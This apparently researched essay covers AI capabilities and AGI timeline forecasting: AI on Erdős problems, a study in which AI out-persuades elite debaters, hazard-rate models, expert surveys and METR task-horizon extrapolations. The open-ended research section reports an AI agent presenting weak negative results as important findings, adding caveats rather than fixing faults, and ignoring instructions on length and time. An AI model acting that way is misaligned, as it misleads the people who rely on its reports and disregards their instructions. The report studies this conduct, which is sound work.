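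A score of 3% is better than it sounds, because Bloom chose only open problems and human mathematicians had solved none of the 68. For the same reason, the test can't reveal problems that mathematicians have solved and Astra could not. It may also understate what the models can do, because a proof in Lean can be far longer than the same proof on paper. The original disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite.

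Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems on the list had been solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Epoch counts every solution, whether or not AI was involved, and Tao's objections apply to the OpenAI release, which doesn't give a success rate under fixed conditions. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news headlines, listed reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Claude had posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is the best-known open problem in pure mathematics, and the Clay Institute offers a $1 million prize for solving it. The institute had not decided who should receive the prize if the proof was right. If mathematicians accept the proof, it will be a far greater achievement than solving any problem on Bloom's list in September.

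Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, says the best models in his area are "at least as good as a solid and indefatigable PhD student". Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, said that GPT-5.6 Pro solved two problems at the first attempt after he had spent considerable time on them. So AI systems have beaten some of the best mathematicians on particular problems, but it is less clear whether they are better across mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI's greatest successes have come on Erdős problems, and that mathematicians are still examining what makes those problems unusual.

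### Persuasion

Under certain conditions, AI systems have also passed experts at persuasion, a task with no answer key. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people online, in the UK and elsewhere, to rate their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the stance again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a nonpolitical topic.

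The researchers, several of them at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, recruited progressively stronger human opponents. Some were ordinary online workers, and others came from the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The researchers also recruited canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

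| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Averages could hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two studies. The best individual, a coached debater, moved opinion by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI models.

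In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's lead in changing minds seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6), and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, those who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This fits Deutsch's view, which allows machines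 to surpass people in speed but not in kind.

The study covers only text conversations between strangers, most lasting about 15 minutes. Experienced politicians, negotiators and salespeople might do better than the people it tested, and speaking face to face might help them. The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the opinion studies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months.

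### Open-ended research

AI systems have done much worse when they had to run a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave these questions to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use the web by itself. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would grade conference submissions.

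The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. It started with ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets that it had made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as important findings. On both questions it dropped its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, it mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. It also ignored instructions about the length of the paper and how long to spend exploring.

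NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of the papers people submit, so a rejection alone wouldn't put the agent below an ordinary researcher, but its scores were very low. It was compared with authors who had worked on the same questions for months, and no human team was given the same six days. More time might not have helped the agent much, as it finished early and spent less than half its model budget.

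Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and found nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. The result predates Astra, and the researchers plan to test newer models on more papers.

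Much of the other evidence that makes AI look better at research measures something other than research ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents beat human experts at training small language models quickly, a task in which a program can score every attempt. AI-written papers have also passed peer review, including one at the main ACL conference on language technology in 2025. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances, and reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated.

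*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) argues that a system can be superhuman in "closed-world" tasks, which have clear rules, and still be brittle in open-ended ones. That describes mathematics and research well, but persuasion is harder to explain, because a political conversation has no fixed rules and the AI models still won. The length of a task may also matter. A conversation lasts minutes, while a research project lasts weeks and gives an agent many chances to pursue a bad idea.

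### Do AI abilities rise together?

If every ability rose at the same rate, progress in mathematics would be a good sign for research too. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for a common factor in the test scores of 39 language models from 2019 to 2025, much as psychologists look for *g* in people. He measured how much of the variation in scores a single component could account for. If four tests all have the same correlation, r, with one another, that share is:

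share = (1 + 3r) ÷ 4

On four tests of knowledge, arithmetic, mathematics and programming, a common factor would account for 100% of the variation in models' scores if the tests ranked models identically, and 25% if they were unrelated. For eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the share was 92%, and the average correlation between the tests was 0.90. In people, the common factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 60%. For models released from September 2024, when developers began to build systems that reason at length before answering, the share was only 64%. Krakauer takes this drop as a sign that models are becoming more specialised.

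The later figure comes from four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm the change. With four models, the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. Saturation may also have contributed, because when most models score above 90% on a test, the small differences between them are largely noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other tests.

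Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. After he removed the common factor from five tests, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. With five equally weighted tests, arithmetic alone would produce an average of about −0.25. This is because the common factor is close to a model's average score, and a model that scores above its own average on some tests must score below it on others.

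Krakauer's evidence that abilities rise together is stronger. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, which makes scores on any two tests look related. When he corrected for release dates, a single factor still accounted for 77% of the variation across five tests and 19 models. The tests were all exam-style questions or short programming problems, so they can't show whether judgement in research improves too.

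A common factor also shows only how models compare with one another, not with humans. Two abilities can improve together and still pass the human level many years apart if one started much further below it.

### What the record shows about a ceiling

AI systems have passed the best humans at chess and Go. They have also passed elite debaters at changing strangers' minds in short text conversations, as long as nobody slows the AI down. In mathematics, they have solved problems that no one who tried had been able to solve, so they are not limited to what humans have already proved. This doesn't show that they are better at the rest of a mathematician's work, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

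General ability remains an open question, partly because these successes belong to different systems. Rybka, for example, could only play chess. Someone could still argue that long, open-ended work requires something that machines will never have. The failed research papers are consistent with that view, but equally consistent with a limit that the next few models will pass, like the ones chess programs met in the 1980s.

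AI scores that leveled off near the human level would be evidence of a real ceiling if the test allowed higher scores and developers were still spending more and trying new methods. Chess and Go ratings allow higher scores, and AI systems' ratings didn't level off near the human level.

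## Why must a forecast of general AI name a date?

Someone convinced that machines can pass the human level still has to say when they will. LeCun has often not given a date. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes his prediction that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". No observation could prove this wrong, because if general AI doesn't exist in 2100, he can say it will come later.

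One working system would refute the opposite claim, that general AI will never arrive, but no amount of waiting could confirm it. Two people who make these claims can argue all their lives without either being proved wrong. If both say what they expect by 2040, their forecasts may conflict, in which case one will be proved wrong by then. They may also find that they agree, because one was thinking of the next two centuries and the other of the next ten years.

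### Two per cent a year

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that the hazard rate for general AI is 2% a year and never changes. If the risk is spread evenly through each year, the chance that general AI arrives within t years is:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−0.02t)

This gives about 18% within 10 years, 63% within 50, 86% within 100 and over 99.9% within 500. (Compounding once a year, with 1 − 0.98^t, gives 64% for 50 years and 87% for 100.) The chance passes 50% after about 35 years. A person with this one belief can truthfully say both that general AI will probably not come soon and that it will almost certainly come eventually.

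The table compares that person with two others. One expects a constant rate of 20%, and the other expects the rate to start at 2% and halve every ten years, perhaps because researchers will use up their promising ideas.

| Hazard rate | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, constant | 18% | 63% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 20%, constant | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
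| 2%, halving every 10 years | 13% | 24% | 25% | 25% |

The first two people would both say that general AI is coming, but they should make very different plans for the next decade. The first and third differ by only five percentage points in the probability they give to its arrival in that decade, yet one is almost certain that it will arrive eventually and the other thinks it probably never will. The conclusion that general AI will almost certainly arrive eventually therefore holds only if the hazard rate doesn't shrink too quickly and nothing else, such as a collapse of civilisation, prevents it first.

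Dates also determine how much people can learn from waiting. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to the constant rates of 20% and 2%, and ten years pass without general AI. The chance of such a wait was 14% at the higher rate and 82% at the lower, so the observer should be 86% confident in the lower one. If the observer had instead given equal weight to 2% and "never", the same ten years would have raised confidence in "never" only from 50% to 55%.

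### "Within centuries"

Chalmers let "before long" mean within centuries, although most advocates of the idea in 2010 expected human-level or superhuman machines within decades. He thought the longer span made his premise conservative but kept the event close enough to be interesting. He distrusted dates based on the growth of computer hardware because he thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

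His personal forecast was more precise. He would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by about 2040, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. A constant hazard rate of 0.8% a year from 2010 is consistent with both statements, giving 21% by 2040, 51% by 2100 and 91% within three centuries. A reader of the premise alone couldn't tell whether to expect human-level AI within a lifetime or long after it.

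In *When Is “Soon”?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that Chalmers was relying on faster change than he had claimed. Chalmers feared that contracts and laws, which human generations use to settle conflicts with each other, could not protect people from far more powerful AI systems. Hanson agreed that these might fail if one machine in a basement unexpectedly grew powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. But Chalmers's phrase "within centuries" also covers gradual change. Hanson imagined the next 300 years bringing as much change as the last 100,000. Each generation would still have roughly as much power as the one before it, so the two could manage their conflicts much as people always have.

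Hanson concluded that calling an event "soon" is often not enough, and that people should compare its timing with that of some other process that matters. A patient who will die of cancer "soon" wants to know whether that means before doctors find a cure, or before the patient's children grow up. The patient might not mind a cancer that progressed ten times faster if everything else went a hundred times faster.

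Chalmers partly answers this. He allowed only decades for each of the two steps from human-level AI to superintelligence, and thought it not unreasonable to expect both within years. If a gap as wide as that between a mouse and a genius opened within two or three human generations of 25 or 30 years each, neighbouring generations would not have comparable power. The danger therefore depends on how long these later steps take, and we can learn little about that from the date of the first human-level system.

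Hanson's test also suggests that a forecast can name an order of events instead of a calendar year. For example, a prediction that superhuman AI will come before a collapse can be checked as soon as either happens.

### What LeCun has ruled out

LeCun does not rule out general AI, though people can easily think he does. The Decoder reported that in December 2025 he called those who expected it in a year or two "completely delusional". An earlier article there quoted him as expecting AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years". He said that while still at Meta, which he was leaving by December 2025, so the five years end around the close of 2030 at the latest.

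For longer periods, he has described what must happen first. In the interview with Manyika, he said that AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, but didn't estimate how long they would take. He expected AI to remain a tool for scientists "for a long time". He also said that a published idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, as happened with deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. These remarks suggest patience, but they aren't a forecast of general AI because they give no date for it.

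When LeCun says "never", he is talking about a method. According to Fortune, he said at Davos in January 2026 that nobody would ever reach human-level intelligence by training language models or by training on text alone. In a September lecture covered by Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he repeated that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence. His alternative is a system that learns an internal model of the physical world and predicts how that world will change. Someone who expects this approach to succeed in ten years and someone who expects it to take a hundred could both agree with everything he said on those two occasions.

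Together, LeCun's statements imply that the chance of general AI is close to zero for the next few years and close to 100% eventually, but they give no odds for the years in between. In January 2026, Hassabis said human-level AGI was five to ten years away, which means between 2031 and 2036. LeCun could accept those dates without taking back any of his statements. They clearly disagree about language models, but whether they disagree about the 2030s depends on how long LeCun thinks the breakthroughs will take.

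### Impossible at any date

A claim that no machine could ever have general intelligence doesn't need a date, because it implies a hazard rate of zero in every year. Supporting it takes an argument about what machines can do in principle. A long series of failures isn't enough, since a low but positive hazard rate would also produce one.

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas defended a claim of this kind using Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. His argument runs roughly as follows:

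1. A computer that proves theorems of arithmetic by fixed rules is equivalent to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, there is a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". The system can't prove G, so G is true.
3. A human who understands the theorem can see that G is true.
4. The human can therefore do something that this computer can't. The same argument works against any other computer, so no computer is equivalent to a human mind.

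The usual objection is to step 3, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised it against an earlier version of the argument. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the computer can prove that conditional statement too. To go further, the human would have to know that the system is consistent, which nobody could expect to know about a program complicated enough to imitate a mind. Human beliefs are also often inconsistent, so it isn't clear that people have the advantage Lucas claimed for them.

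The objection is convincing, but even if it failed, the argument would have limited practical importance. A machine that could not recognise that its own sentence G is true might still outdo people at every job they have. Chalmers also gives Lucas the answer he gives Penrose, that engineers might build devices that use whatever process the brain uses.

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that general AI is impossible, and otherwise assumes a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, should put the chance of general AI within 100 years at 78%, instead of the 86% implied by the hazard rate alone. Their estimate can never rise above 90%, however long the period.

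### Why one year is not enough

If vague dates cause so much confusion, people might seem to need only a year. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that a single year is misleading too. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who is known for expecting powerful AI early. Ord reports Kokotajlo's estimate of when an AI system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

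- The most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then.
- The median is 2030, so he thinks it equally likely to come before or after that point.
- The 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gives a 10% chance to an earlier date and another 10% to a later one.

All three answers come from the same belief. A newspaper could print "2028", but Kokotajlo thinks the event probably won't have happened by then. "2030" is better, but Ord expects almost everyone to hear "in four years" as "in three to five years", and they would then overlook the one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 25 years.

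The table below divides the same estimate by American presidential terms. The first two columns of figures follow from Ord's numbers, and the last converts them into an average hazard rate.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance if it has not come before | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 11% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% | 35% | 10% |
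| After January 2037 | 24% | | |

The hazard rate rises and then falls, which is reasonable because if no such system exists by the mid-2030s, the problem will have turned out to be harder than it looked in 2026. A forecast that gives only a single year doesn't show this change. It also encourages people to plan for one term, and Ord thinks it would be a mistake to prepare only for the most likely one, 2029 to 2033.

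Ord's estimate is later and wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He is forecasting transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with people's, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His figures imply a hazard rate of about 3% a year for the first three years, then 6% until 2038, and an average of 2% for the rest of the interval. Someone who shared his view and was still waiting in 2038 would be roughly where the person in the first example started.

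Ord illustrates the use of such an estimate with a book that needs five years to have any effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Without that probability, an author might see the median of 2038 and ignore the risk of finishing too late, or hear that transformative AI could arrive within five years and never start.

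Broad estimates also explain some apparent disagreements about facts. If one person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and another says it will more probably take ten or twenty, both are right on Ord's figures. The labels "short timelines" and "long timelines" add to the confusion because their meanings have changed. Ord cites an essay in which Helen Toner writes that "short" used to mean ten to twenty years, and that many people with supposedly long timelines now expect human-level AI in that same range.

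### How wide should the range be?

Ord gives two reasons for forecasting a wide range of dates. The first is that well-informed people disagree greatly, so anyone with a narrow range must assume that most of the others are mistaken. In January 2025, for instance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gives a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The second reason is that many of these forecasters have wide ranges themselves.

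The best objection is that disagreement among forecasters doesn't oblige anyone to average their opinions. Ord treats the forecasters as equally well placed to judge, but a researcher who has examined the arguments closely, and found that some forecasters have not, can reasonably give them less weight. Some of the disagreement may also come from forecasters predicting different things. Amodei and Erdil described different events, and a system could outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything for years before companies had automated all remote work. Combining their dates makes the timing of each event look more uncertain than it is.

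The objection is a fair one to Ord's first reason, but it barely weakens his second. Kokotajlo was estimating the date of one event without averaging his opinion with those of people who expect it late, and his 80% interval is still more than 23 years wide. So a forecaster who doesn't defer to others at all may still need a range of decades, though the objection gives some reason to doubt that the range should extend to a century.

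Ord's range runs from 2029 to 2126, but the forecast can be tested sooner because Ord also gives probabilities for shorter periods. Suppose a critic gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, compared with Ord's 20%. If it doesn't arrive in that time, the result favours Ord by 8 to 5, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that outcome (80% and 50%). If it does arrive, the result favours the critic by 5 to 2. Either result would be evidence about whose forecast was better, though not decisive evidence.

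The event in a forecast has to be clear enough for people to agree on whether it happened. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it from below, but once they are in the mist they can't say exactly when they entered. He prefers to forecast the point at which AI changes civilisation, because most preparations must be finished by then, though observers might argue for years about whether it had passed. A stricter test, such as whether AI could replace people in 99% of remote jobs, is easier to check. But the result might depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans, and those jobs would matter little to anyone preparing for powerful AI.

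### When people could build it, and when they will

In July 2026, Ord listed another mistake, which is to forecast when people *could* build advanced AI instead of when they *will*. The earliest possible date depends on knowledge and hardware, but the actual date also depends on whether investors fund the work, governments permit it and developers choose to continue.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the knowledge and hardware needed for general AI will exist by 2035, and a 75% chance that, if they do, someone will have used them to build it by then. The chance that general AI will exist by 2035 is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. One forecaster could say that general AI will probably be possible by 2035, and another that it probably won't exist by then, without disagreeing.

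Chalmers forecasts the first kind of date, since his premises hold only "absent defeaters" such as wars and decisions not to build. The difference matters more now that people in the industry have asked for restraint. Amodei has called for developers to slow the race to build the most advanced models, a call that LeCun opposed in the lecture that Alliancy covered. If developers slowed down, general AI could arrive well after the date in a forecast that assumed they wouldn't, even if the forecaster was right about the technology.

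"Could" has another meaning that can mislead. Legg said in December 2025 that minimal AGI could arrive as early as 2028, according to The Decoder. This is consistent with thinking that 2028 is unlikely, though a listener might take it as a prediction for that year. Kokotajlo's 10% chance by 2027 is more informative because it puts a probability on what will happen.

### Forecasts whose dates have passed

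Early researchers often named a date. The table lists six of their forecasts and the status of each in late 2026. Chalmers collected those by Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil.

| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | By when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | After five minutes of questions, an average person would mistake a computer for a human at least 30% of the time | About 2000 | Missed |
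| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines could do any work that a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, in 2005 or later | 2030 | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | A "singularity", or runaway growth in machine intelligence | 2021 | Missed |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2030 | Open |

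All four forecasts whose dates have passed were too early. This is a reason to be careful with confident early dates, but these six forecasts are not a fair sample of what experts believed. Chalmers chose his four to show how cautious he was by comparison, and Yudkowsky later disowned his estimate and the hardware extrapolation behind it.

A missed date also doesn't show that the event is impossible. LeCun recalls a 1960s prediction, which he credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that a computer would be the world's best chess player within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, about two decades after that deadline.

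Forecasters who give probabilities can be wrong by different amounts. The Brier score, a common measure of this error, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If "more probable than not" meant 51%, Good's forecast scored 0.51², or 0.26. Someone who had been 95% sure would have scored 0.90. Showing whether a person is a good judge takes an average over many forecasts.

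Nobody can do this calculation for LeCun's "at some point in the future" or for Harris's undated argument, because neither includes a probability for any date.

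## What do forecasts give for 2030, 2050 and 2100?

Several groups publish forecasts of general AI, or something close to it, that name both an event and a date. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It ran the latest in December 2024 but released the results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. The panel's latest figures on general AI are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who submits one. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, models AI progress and updates its forecasts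 every few months.

The table also includes a recent poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, which Playtech describes in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Another entry is the very sceptical forecast Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made in *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely* (2023).

| Source | Date made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
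| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2098 |
| FRI experts | April–May 2026 | Over half the panel agrees that a commercial AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens by then |
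| FRI superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens by then |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and meets three other conditions, including one in robotics | Median October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project (Brendan Halstead) | Mid-2026 | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
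| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | A system does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for | 22% of respondents say it exists, 24% expect it within two years, 4% say never |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | AI can do nearly all valuable human work at roughly human cost or less | 0.4% by 2043 |

Metaculus forecasters are among the most confident that general AI will arrive by 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 they gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The FRI experts' answers imply less than 20% by 2030 and about 40% by 2050. AI Impacts' respondents put the chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2050 above 50%, but the chance for every occupation below 50%. For 2100, the FRI experts give 80%, while AI Impacts' figure for every occupation is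 a little over 50%.

Averaging these dates would make little sense because they are for different events. FRI leaves out physical work. Metaculus requires a system to pass a Turing test in which the judges try to expose it, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, considers the Metaculus definition too strict because it includes robotics, where progress is slower, and too lax because it doesn't require a system to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The AI Futures milestone concerns only programming, so it could come years before general AI.

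### From a median of 2050 to a chance by 2050

FRI asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that general AI exists. It then asked in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second. The year applies only to the futures in which the panel agrees before 2100, so the chance by 2050 is roughly:

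P(by 2050) ≈ 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

On the same condition, the experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying those by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, some years after the headline median.

Multiplying the two medians gives only an approximate answer because they may come from different people. Suppose three panellists give general AI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of coming before 2100. If it does come by then, they give it a 50%, 30% and 90% chance of coming by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each panellist's two answers gives 30%, 24% and about 86%, with a median of 30%. FRI could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

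The question also concerns what the panel will agree on, so a panellist might expect a qualifying system in 2045 but think the others would argue about it until 2050. FRI corrected an earlier report that used this format, *Introducing LEAP*, because it had presented forecasts of what other panellists would say as if they were probabilities of the event. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A footnote in the 2026 report also describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher standard than the 90th-percentile professional in the main text.

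### Every task and every job

The largest known effect of wording appears in the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. Both groups had to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only feasibility, not adoption.

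*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every job only by 2116. This difference has appeared in every survey, even though a job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the estimate for occupations was 122 years.

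| Survey | Every task, 50% by | Every occupation, 50% by | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. Before answering about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or answered about adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Because the two sets of questions differ in all these ways, the surveys can't show which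 difference matters most.

The form of the question also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents to name the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. It asked the other half for the chance of the event happening within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues gave the two versions equal weight because they had no evidence that either was more accurate, so the published date of 2047 lies between the two groups' answers.

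AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the questions about tasks and occupations and reporting a range instead of a single median. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is a fairer summary of what the researchers believed than a median of 2047 or 2116.

Forecast dates also depend on the share of tasks that AI must be able to do. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences when AI systems would be able to do various shares of all the tasks that people are paid for. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and the same chance that it would be able to do 99% within 50 years. Going from 90% to 99% was therefore expected to take as long as reaching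 90%, which may help explain why definitions that include the word "every" produce late dates.

Surveys also depend on who replies. In 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about 10%, and analysed the answers of 1,580 people. Its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than other researchers did.

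### The next few years: extrapolating task horizons

Surveys collect opinions, and many respondents have never made a forecast. To predict the next few years, forecasters can instead use measured trends, the best known of which is METR's series of task horizons.

METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mainly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks many times and fits a curve to the results:

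P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's task horizon at 50% success is h, because the exponent is zero when t equals h. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put h at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In spring 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same model's horizon at 80% success was only 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

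The horizon's growth rate depends on the period measured. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody knows whether the fastest rate has continued.

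The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach three possible targets for general AI if it started at 16 hours in April 2026 and kept doubling at a constant rate.

| Target | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | Late 2027 | August 2028 | Spring 2030 |
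| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | Spring 2029 | Spring 2030 | Mid-2033 |

The data don't show which row to use. A system that completes month-long programming projects might handle longer ones by dividing them up, or it might lose track of the goal in the second year. Horizons in law or nursing may also differ from those in software. The table uses a 50% success rate, which is too low for most employers. Requiring 80% would lower the starting point to about three hours and add more than two doublings to every entry.

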